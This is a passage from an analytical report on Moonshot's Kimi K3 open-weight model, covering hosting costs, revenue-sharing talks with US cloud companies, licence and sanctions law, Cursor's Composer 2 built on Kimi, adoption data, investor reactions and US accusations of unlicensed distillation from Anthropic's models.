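The laboratory can do without a cloud company's K3 service only if it can run 2.8 trillion weights itself. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that divides most of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. K3.1 Pro, which has the same total number of weights, uses about 104 billion at a time, or less than 4 per cent, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This design greatly reduces the calculations for each token. But the next token may need different groups, so the computer has to keep all the weights in memory.

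Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so they alone fill more than 11 chips. The computer also needs memory for the conversations it is processing. Since servers usually hold eight of these chips, the smallest practical arrangement is two servers, with 16 chips in total.

If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, 16 cost about $35,000 a month, whether or not anyone uses them. At Moonshot's price, $35,000 buys about 2.3 billion tokens of output. In an office of 1,000 people, each would have to generate more than two million tokens a month before renting the chips became cheaper. The break-even point is somewhat lower in practice because Moonshot also charges for input. A host can spread the same fixed cost over many customers, whose busy periods fall at different times. It also employs engineers who know how to keep the system running.

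As an intermediate option, a company can rent computers from Amazon and run K3 on them itself, as HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes. The customer needs no agreement with Moonshot if it uses K3 only internally, and Amazon probably doesn't either, because it is not the one providing the model. A cloud company could therefore earn something from K3 without a deal, but only from customers that could set it up and keep the chips busy.

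### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

On 26 August, Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3 services on each company's cloud, according to three people familiar with the negotiations. They said this was in line with what it had asked of other major customers. The talks were at an early stage. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese company Chinasoft International had announced a revenue-sharing deal in July. Reuters also reported that Alibaba was seeking a share of revenue from large users of its own new open model.

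The size of Moonshot's share was unresolved, and so was how to check it. Cloud companies charge for K3 by the token, and only the host sees how many tokens its customers use. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the company counting the tokens is also the one that has to pay. At a 30 per cent share, if a host with $100 million in K3 sales under-reported them by 5 per cent, Moonshot would lose $1.5 million. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as K3 revenue when, for example, a customer gets a discount for buying several cloud services together.

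The third issue was access to data. The most thorough way for a developer to check the token counts is to inspect the host's records, but these may contain customers' prompts and the model's answers. The Next Web thought data access was the issue most likely to decide the talks, because before businesses sent K3 anything sensitive, they would want to know what a Chinese company could see. An independent auditor could help, as could reports that gave Moonshot only token totals.

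Amazon seems to have reached an agreement first. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai on 21 September that Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock and that Moonshot's revenue sharing with overseas cloud companies had taken effect, with the companies paying according to how much their customers used the model. Alibaba's cloud business had made a similar arrangement. Neither 吕 nor TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* gave the percentage, so Amazon may be paying much less than 30%. TMTPost called it the first time a Chinese developer had supplied the world's three largest cloud companies in return for a share of revenue. That seems premature, since both outlets named only Amazon as having added K3 and said Moonshot was still working on agreements with several overseas cloud companies.

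Microsoft had less need to hurry because its Azure customers had been able to use K3 through Fireworks AI since July, as TechNode reported. If Fireworks is one of Moonshot's certified partners, neither Microsoft nor its customers need their own agreement with Moonshot for this access. A direct deal would let Microsoft run the model itself and keep any revenue that now goes to Fireworks.

Amazon's decision is weak evidence that American companies depend on Moonshot. Bedrock already offered models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax, and Amazon could have kept selling those. Moonshot also depends on Amazon. IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026) reported two weeks before K3's weights were released that Moonshot used Amazon's data centres to serve customers around the world and had begun selling through Amazon's software marketplace. Each company had something the other wanted, and a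 revenue share is an ordinary way to divide the gains. It is still unusual for the platform to pay the developer a cut, since The Next Web notes that the platform normally takes a cut and the developer gets the rest.

A host's customers may have to accept stricter terms than people who download the weights. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their outputs to build or improve any AI system that competes with Kimi. It can immediately suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of a breach, so an American start-up that used Kimi through Databricks to help train a competing model could lose access. The public K3 licence, which applies to companies that run the model on their own chips, contains no such ban. The ban protects Moonshot's business more obviously than Databricks', so Moonshot may have asked for it.

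### Whether Moonshot could enforce the licence

Amazon might also have ignored the licence and hosted K3 without paying. Whether Moonshot could have stopped it depends partly on copyright. A software licence normally permits things that copyright law would otherwise forbid, such as copying the program. If copyright does not protect weights, a host does not need Moonshot's permission to copy them.

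It is uncertain whether American copyright law protects weights. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company could not stop another publisher from copying the listings in its directory. Compiling them had taken work, but copyright requires some creativity, and an alphabetical list of subscribers had none. An opponent of copyright in weights would argue that although Moonshot spent heavily on K3, a training program calculated the model's 2.8 trillion numbers and no person chose any of them. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright.

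Moonshot could reply that its staff designed the model, selected the training data and decided which answers to reward. It could also compare the weights to compiled software, which copyright protects even though a program called a compiler generates the machine instructions from code that people wrote. But K3's weights are not a translation of any human-written text. The argument against protection therefore seems stronger, though a court could decide otherwise.

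Copyright protects the code and documentation that come with the weights more clearly than it protects the weights themselves. This gives Moonshot only limited power over a host, because the host could write its own code or adapt one of the free programs that already run K3, such as vLLM and SGLang.

If a court found that copyright protected the weights, a host that ignored the licence could be liable for infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of a free software licence may be infringing copyright, and Moonshot wrote its requirements as conditions. A court could order the host to stop serving K3 and hand over its profit from the model. For the cloud company in the earlier example, that profit would be $40 million, more than the $30 million it had saved by not paying Moonshot.

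Without copyright, Moonshot would have to sue for breach of contract and show that the host had accepted the terms. A signature or a click on "I agree" would be better evidence than a download from a page that displays a licence, though a large cloud company could hardly claim it didn't know the terms. If Moonshot won, it would probably recover about what the host should have paid, so the host would have risked little more than the original fee and its legal costs. The licence also does not specify which country's law applies or where the parties should settle disputes. They might spend months arguing about that first, and a newer model could replace K3 in the meantime.

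A host also has commercial reasons to sign. Moonshot can offer its partners technical help or early access to its next model, and refuse both to a company that hosts K3 without paying. Amazon and Microsoft also license their own software and would not want customers to ignore those licences. Moonshot therefore has some power over large hosts even if its copyright claim is weak, though it has much less over a small host in a country where it is unlikely to sue.

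### Why a contract is easier to block than a download

On the day Moonshot released the weights, Interconnected argued that the agreement that brings Moonshot revenue also gives the US government an easier way to intervene. Under the K2 licence, an American host could download the model and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Under the K3 licence, it has to sign a contract with a Chinese company and will probably have to pay it.

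Two of the government's tools can stop transactions. Under a rule on information and communications technology and services, the Commerce Department can block deals with companies linked to "foreign adversaries", including China, if it considers the deals a risk to national security. The government can also put a company on a sanctions list, which makes it illegal for Americans to do business with it, including under a signed revenue-sharing agreement. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List, by contrast, would restrict exports to it but would not in itself stop Amazon from paying for a model it already had.

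It is less clear that the government could use these powers against a free download. The powers rest largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Congress later exempted imports and exports of information, such as books and films. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and expert on export and transaction controls, has suggested that downloading open weights could count as an exempt transfer of information rather than a "service" the government can control. According to Interconnected, he thinks it is unclear whether courts would allow a ban on such downloads.

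Payment alone might not remove the exemption, which also covers commercial imports. An American can buy a novel from a publisher in a country under sanctions, and Amazon could argue that it was likewise paying Moonshot for information. But an agreement that also included regular audits, technical support or access to data would look much more like a service. Under the Treasury's sanctions rules, the exemption also generally does not cover works that do not yet exist when the parties make their deal, so a contract that promised Amazon future Kimi models would be easier to block than one that covered only K3.

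If the government imposed sanctions on Moonshot, the K3 licence would require a large American host to have an agreement that American law prohibited. The host could keep serving K3 without Moonshot's permission, and Moonshot would struggle to collect damages in the US while under sanctions. But a company as large as Amazon would probably rather remove one model than explain to the government why it was still selling it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, so the cloud companies knew of the risk when they began negotiating.

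A drug laboratory that ran K3 on its own chips would be less exposed to sanctions. It would have no contract with Moonshot and send it no money, so the government would have to persuade a court that downloading or using the weights was itself a prohibited transaction. Sanctions could therefore remove K3 from the big American clouds, where most customers would use it, without stopping the few companies that can run it themselves.

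## American products and research built on Chinese models

American cloud companies resell Chinese models under their original names. Other American companies retrain Chinese models and sell the results as their own, so customers may not know whose weights they are using. The best-documented example is Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a popular programming tool.

### How Cursor came to use Kimi

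Cursor offers models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) points out that both companies also sell coding tools at low flat rates, so Cursor depends on two of its main competitors and has little freedom to set its prices. This gave Cursor a strong reason to develop its own model.

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a user known as Fynn found this out within hours by recording the program's internet traffic, which showed Cursor requesting a model with "kimi-k2p5-rl" in its name. The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, but eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* also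 credits users.

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, quickly confirmed the connection, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it had been a mistake to leave Kimi out of the announcement. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership".

The companies did not publish the terms of that partnership. K2.5's public licence had the same naming rule as K2's, which applied to products earning more than $20 million a month. In late 2025, Cursor announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, or over $83 million a month, so it probably broke the rule at first if it relied on the public licence. But Moonshot may have waived the rule in its agreement with Fireworks.

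The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists three Chinese models that Cursor considered: Moonshot's K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. K2.5 answered 83 per cent of questions about programming correctly, against 79 for GLM-5 and 69 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, which measured how well the models kept track of edits to a file and predicted Cursor's private code. Cursor chose K2.5 because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The candidates were close enough that Cursor would have taken another if Moonshot had charged much for K2.5.

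The team's report does not mention testing an American model as a base. VentureBeat argues that the available American models were too small. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion weights for each token, compared with K2.5's 32 billion, and Google's largest Gemma 3 model had only 27 billion weights in total. This is plausible, but size only roughly predicts how good a model will be after retraining, and VentureBeat had no results from an American model trained with Cursor's method.

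### What Cursor added

Cursor first trained K2.5 on a large amount of additional text, most of it code. It then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for successful attempts at coding tasks in a copy of Cursor's software. Fireworks ran the model during these attempts, while Cursor updated the weights on a separate training system and sent Fireworks the changes. Cursor therefore had the weights themselves, not just access to the model's outputs through a host.

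On CursorBench, a test based on the work of Cursor's own engineers, K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. But Cursor wrote the test and trained the model for the same kind of work. On a public test of fixing software in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Cursor measured K2.5 at 65.1 on that test, but Moonshot had reported 73.0, which would make the improvement only 0.7 points.

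Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same K2.5 weights. Cursor's own training made up 85 per cent of the total computing for that model, according to *Model Drop* (2026), or nearly six times Moonshot's share.

Cursor's training would have achieved far less if it had started from random weights, so these figures do not mean that Moonshot contributed only a quarter of Composer 2's ability. The figures probably also leave out Moonshot's earlier experiments, which Cursor would have had to repeat in some form to make a similar base itself.

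### How Cursor replaced Kimi

In June, Cursor announced that it was training a model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that the companies had trained the model on over 100,000 chips, and that it had more than 1.5 trillion weights and no longer used Kimi. SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock.

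SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint model was meant to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceXAI released it in July as Grok 4.5 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*).

Less than four months after launching Composer 2, Cursor had an American replacement for its Chinese base model. The second premise of the dependence argument, that the home country cannot soon match the foreign model, was false in this case. But few companies can find a partner with 100,000 chips. A smaller company could pay to use Grok 4.5 but would not get weights to retrain.

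### Airbnb, Lindy and the 80 per cent estimate

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service chatbots because it is cheap and about as capable as leading American models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the example of Lindy, an American start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

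Luong also repeats a venture capitalist's rough estimate, not based on a survey, that 80 per cent of American start-ups use Chinese base models. That seems far too high for all start-ups, since many use only closed models. It is more believable as a share of the start-ups that build on open models. If a quarter of start-ups built on open models, 80 per cent of them would be a fifth of all start-ups.

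### What download counts measure

Luong reports that total downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish models, overtook those of American models in August 2025. Between 8 November and 8 December, seven of the ten most downloaded models with more than three billion weights were Chinese. By the end of the year, users had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, more than for any Western model family.

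Download totals do not measure how many people use a model. An automated testing system that fetches a model 50 times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month, while a company that downloads a model once may use it to serve a million customers. The totals also do not show how many downloads came from American companies. Because China restricts access to Hugging Face, the totals may also leave out much of the use of Chinese models in China.

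The derivatives range from heavily retrained models to copies merely compressed to save memory. Hugging Face counts only the ones people upload, so it misses private ones such as Composer 2, one of the most commercially important derivatives of a Chinese model.

Token counts are a closer measure of use. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) handled 64 per cent of weekly tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in January 2025 and 62 per cent a year later, but only 23 per cent in July 2026. Their traffic still grew almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but the whole market grew faster.

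The other 77 per cent includes open American models and those of smaller developers, as well as Chinese ones. OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to compare prices, and its figures leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Visits to chatbot websites show almost the opposite pattern. Luong cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which American models received 93 per cent of visits worldwide in August 2025. That figure excludes phone apps and models that run inside other companies' products, as Qwen does at Airbnb. Both results can be true if most people talk to ChatGPT while a growing number of businesses run Chinese models in the background.

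### Chinese models in scientific papers

Scientists usually name the models they use, so their papers offer a more direct measure. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models. Software then separated studies that used a model from those that only mentioned one, and removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. In tests, the software was 89 per cent accurate at identifying whether a study had used a model. Dunivin, who works in Germany, used a DeepSeek model to label the software's training examples.

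That left about 157,000 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. The most useful for this purpose used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, because the researchers had to choose one. A paper that compares ten models may include Qwen only for completeness.

In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of single-family papers used an open-weight model. Of these, 61 per cent used a Chinese one, or about 27 per cent of all single-family papers. Most of the papers using Chinese models used Qwen, which appeared in 22 per cent of single-family papers, compared with 44 per cent for GPT. Kimi appeared in only 19 of 16,125 papers. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers, while the recent Kimi models are very large. Papers also take months to appear, so these figures could not show how scientists would respond to K3.

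Much of this use was in China. After adjusting for the date and field of research, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of single-family papers with a lead or senior author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. The figure was 9.2 per cent for papers with no observed link to China, up from 0.3 per cent in 2023. This second group includes European and other non-American researchers, so the American share could be higher or lower.

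The comparison between countries is also missing a lot of data. Dunivin could identify an author's country for 77 per cent of all single-family papers but for only 40 per cent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. If the authors whose country is unknown were mostly in China, the real difference between the two groups would be larger than the estimate.

### Whether openness strengthens the developer

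Luong argues that wide use of their models helps Chinese developers improve through two feedback loops. In the first, a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders adapt them, and Chinese developers learn from the results and release better models, which attract more users. In the second, Chinese factories and robot makers run small open models and improve the models with the data they collect.

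There is good evidence that outsiders improve open models. ByteDance, for example, turned one of Alibaba's models into a video-captioning model that became the most downloaded large model on Hugging Face in late 2025. It is less clear how much these improvements help the original developer. Cursor published a detailed report on its training methods, which Moonshot could learn from, but did not publish the Composer 2 weights. Chinese developers clearly learn from each other's releases. Moonshot, for instance, used a design for Kimi K2 very similar to the one DeepSeek had published for V3.

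Releasing a model openly can also deprive its developer of feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic can learn from how people use their services, including which answers customers correct. When a company runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba gets none of this information. Taboga counts customer data among American developers' main advantages, though competitors may recover some of its value through distillation.

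Meta's experience suggests that users have only weak loyalty to a model family, even though tools and habits might encourage them to stay. Programmers write software to make popular models run faster, and a company that has adapted its systems to one model has a reason to choose the next version. Yet Meta's Llama models appeared in 59 per cent of the papers that used several model families in 2024, and in only 41 per cent by 2026. Luong reports that Meta began to move away from open weights partly because Chinese developers had used Llama to improve their own models.

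There is less evidence for the second loop. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong that used AI and high-definition cameras to inspect its products. This reduced equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year, but Luong does not show that a model developer received the factory's data or used it to improve a model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered".

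### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Taboga, of Italy's central bank, compared share prices around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 with those around the launch of K3 in July 2026. Taboga measured the price change between the first and last day of each period for market indexes, large technology companies and Chinese AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed in July, so for them Taboga used share futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges.

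| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Z.ai | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |

The American indexes fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia lost 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 in the first drop but only 1.5 points more in the second, when Z.ai lost over a third of its value.

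Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two models. DeepSeek reported very low training costs for R1 and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors concluded that AI developers might need fewer chips.

K3 was much less of a bargain. Running it through every test in Artificial Analysis' index cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $5,631 for Fable 5 and only $640 for Grok 4.5. K3 mattered because it gave customers another good supplier, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and had few other sources of income.

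The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, since the study was not designed to separate the effect of the models from other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also reassessing chip stocks and reacting to renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Z.ai and MiniMax were not listed in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have hurt their shares even more. Taboga attributes the small losses of Alibaba and Tencent to their many other businesses, but both also own part of Moonshot and may have gained from its success.

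Taboga concludes that open-weight competition mainly threatens companies that depend on selling access to a model. Alphabet also has its search and cloud businesses, and can offer customers support and legal guarantees that don't come with a downloaded model. If this reading is right, investors saw the Chinese models as substitutes and expected K3 to take customers from other Chinese developers. Those developers could then win customers back if Moonshot charged too much.

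### What a company would lose

A company can use a Chinese model every day without depending on its developer. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen's weights, Airbnb could keep running its chatbots on the version it already had, and software could still look up new prices and booking details for the model. Airbnb would lose only the improvements in later versions, which may not matter much for answering routine questions.

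A company that rents a model has less protection, because DeepSeek can immediately cut off customers of its own service. An American host might also stop offering an open DeepSeek model for legal or commercial reasons, but its customers could then switch to another host or, if they could afford the chips, run the weights themselves.

A ban on Chinese models could be worse for a company than a developer's decision to close its models, because a ban might also cover weights the company already had. A ban in April 2026 would have forced Cursor to repeat its training on a different model or rely more heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. By July, Cursor also had Grok 4.5 as an alternative.

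Switching costs help determine how much a developer can charge for its next version. A company that changes models may have to rewrite its prompts, reconnect its software and repeat its safety tests. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with 23 cents for open models that performed about 90 per cent as well. Some customers were probably paying to avoid the trouble of switching, but others may have needed the extra quality or trusted the provider more. The big American developers' share later fell, which suggests that many customers will switch eventually.

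Companies that retrain models invest the most in one set of weights, but they can reuse their data, coding tasks and training software with another model. Cursor had tried part of its training method on a small Qwen model as well as on K2.5. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* argues that control over this further training is becoming a more important advantage than the choice of model. Fireworks has a commercial interest in making this claim because it sells tools for such training, but Cursor's move from Kimi to Grok is consistent with it.

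Suppose Moonshot's next model would be worth $24 million to a company over a year, and a competitor's would be worth $19.2 million. If adapting the competitor's model costs $3 million and adapting Moonshot's costs nothing, the company should pay Moonshot up to $7.8 million, which is the $4.8 million difference in value plus the $3 million it saves by staying with Moonshot. But a company like Cursor would have to retrain Moonshot's new model too. If that also costs $3 million, staying saves nothing, and Moonshot can charge no more than $4.8 million.

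## Learning from a rival's model without a licence

Cursor had Kimi's weights and, through Fireworks, Moonshot's permission to use them. A developer cannot download the weights of Claude or GPT, but it can ask either model questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. American officials say Moonshot used it on Anthropic's Fable to build K3.

### How distillation works

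The developer collects questions, such as programming problems, and has a model called the teacher answer them. It discards the bad answers, which is easy with programming because it can run the code, and trains its own model, called the student, on the rest, one token at a time.

A developer that owns the teacher can use more than the text of its answers. Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every possible one. If the question is which metal is liquid at room temperature, the teacher might give mercury 90 per cent, gallium 9 per cent and iron almost nothing. Call the teacher's probability for token i p_i and the student's q_i. Training then reduces

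L = −Σ p_i log q_i,

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns that mercury is the best answer, and also that gallium, which melts at 30°C, is a much better wrong answer than iron. With only the text, p is 1 for mercury and 0 for everything else, so the student learns nothing about gallium from that question. Providers of closed models show customers the text and at most a few of the probabilities, so an outsider needs more answers to learn the same amount.

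Text alone can still save a lot of computing. In reinforcement learning, a model may need about 1,000 attempts at a certain kind of problem to produce one success to learn from, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. Imitation alone rarely takes the student past the teacher, but the student can start from the teacher's level and continue by trial and error.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation legitimate and notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Some developers also let outsiders distil their models. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for example, expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs.

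### Why providers forbid it

Most leading providers of closed models, including Anthropic, ban outsiders from distilling them, as CNN reported in February 2026. The ban applies even to paying customers.

The main reason to object to unlicensed distillation is commercial. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion tokens, which would have cost about $1.45 million even at Fable's output price of $50 per million. An ordinary customer helps fund research by paying for years, but a company that distils the model can stop paying once it has a competing model, and may then take other customers away.

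According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI also warned in a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee that safeguards often disappear when a developer copies a model's abilities, which makes misuse in biology or chemistry easier. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, adds that a developer can use a distilled model in its own research, which gives it a better starting point for its next model.

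But the ban also protects providers from ordinary competition. It applies equally to an American start-up that opens an account in its own name, pays the full price and wants to build a model safer than Claude.

### The dispute over Fable and K3

American companies had been making such accusations long before K3. Just Security traces them to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's API. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, responded on 23 April with a memo calling for companies and the government to share more information about distillation, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Uren (2026), in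 *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen American technology and could impose sanctions if it found any, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

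On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name on X of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and using restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, repeated the accusation and called the alleged conduct a "heist".

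Moonshot denied the accusation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that one employee, Randy Xian, joked on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days. The timing is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot trained all of K3 on Fable's outputs, but a weaker one against the claim that those outputs helped, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model in days. Moonshot would also have had longer if it had obtained access to Fable before 1 July, and it could have spent months distilling older Claude models.

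The same week, Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" where Chinese companies' distillation amounted to theft. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration accepted small-scale or authorised distillation, which Kratsios called vital to open innovation, but treated large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts or in breach of a provider's terms as theft. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

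China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Its spokesperson said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and promised "all measures necessary" against actions that harmed Chinese interests. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to those models.

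### What happened after July

The American government gave its most detailed account on 8 September. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and called it the "critical core" of the companies' approach to developing models. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They estimated, according to MeriTalk, that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

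Two days later Anthropic published its own report, in which it said it had disrupted distillation by seven China-based laboratories and again named Alibaba's campaign as the largest, according to ThePrint. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of misusing customers' data. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) summarises the charge as leaking Chinese users' data to Claude to distil the model. This charge could embarrass the companies at home more than a complaint from Washington would. China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the American officials' accusations as baseless in fact and law.

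Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The others involved weaker Claude models. Proof that someone collected Fable's answers would not establish that those answers went into K3. The case may also have occurred after K3's launch, since the reporting period continued for weeks afterward.

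Stronger proof would normally require information from both companies. Anthropic's records could show which accounts put which questions to Fable, but only Moonshot knows what it trained K3 on. Because K3's weights are public, Anthropic might be able to test for copying without Moonshot's help. It could calculate the probability that K3 gives to the exact answers that suspicious accounts received, and compare it with the probability K3 gives to similar answers that Fable wrote for other people. If the first is much higher, K3 was probably trained on the answers those accounts received. If K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, that would be weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

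The threatened sanctions had apparently not arrived by late November, when Reuters described Moonshot's difficulties in terms of chips and distillation. Amazon was offering K3 on Bedrock by 21 September despite the threat. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Whether Moonshot is sanctioned may therefore depend more on relations between the two governments than on what anyone can prove about its training data.

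### How much distillation explains

The September advisory supports the view that Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying. On that view, they would fall further behind the frontier if American companies cut off access to their models.

The number of tokens involved suggests that Claude's answers played a smaller role. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February were split among three companies. At 1,000 tokens each, which roughly fits the agencies' "billions of tokens" over "millions of interactions", they come to 16 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly 1,000 times as many, so Claude's answers cannot have supplied most of the information in such a model. A developer also cannot learn from them how to keep thousands of chips working together on a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

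Distilled answers matter more in the last stages of training, when a model already trained on a great deal of text learns to write working programs and carry out long tasks. These stages can change a model greatly, as Cursor's retraining of K2.5 showed. A few billion tokens of good examples could save a developer much of the trial and error.

In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution accepts that distillation is a real problem, but argues that the narrow gap between K3 and the best American models makes it much harder to attribute Chinese progress to distillation alone. He credits the talent and resources that China has put into AI.

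A developer that quickly copied each new rival model would also stay close, so closeness alone does not settle the matter. Chan's argument is more persuasive given that Moonshot, by Xian's account, had little time with Fable, and that K3 ranked above Fable for web page design on Arena, which would be surprising if Moonshot had only imitated Fable.

K3's weakness at hacking, however, is consistent with distillation from Fable. A company that distils a public model can learn only from the answers the provider lets customers have, and providers block many requests for help with hacking. K3 was good at the tasks that Fable does for everyone and poor at the ones it often refuses. But Moonshot may have trained K3 for office work and programming because customers pay for those.

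### The delay to GLM-5.5

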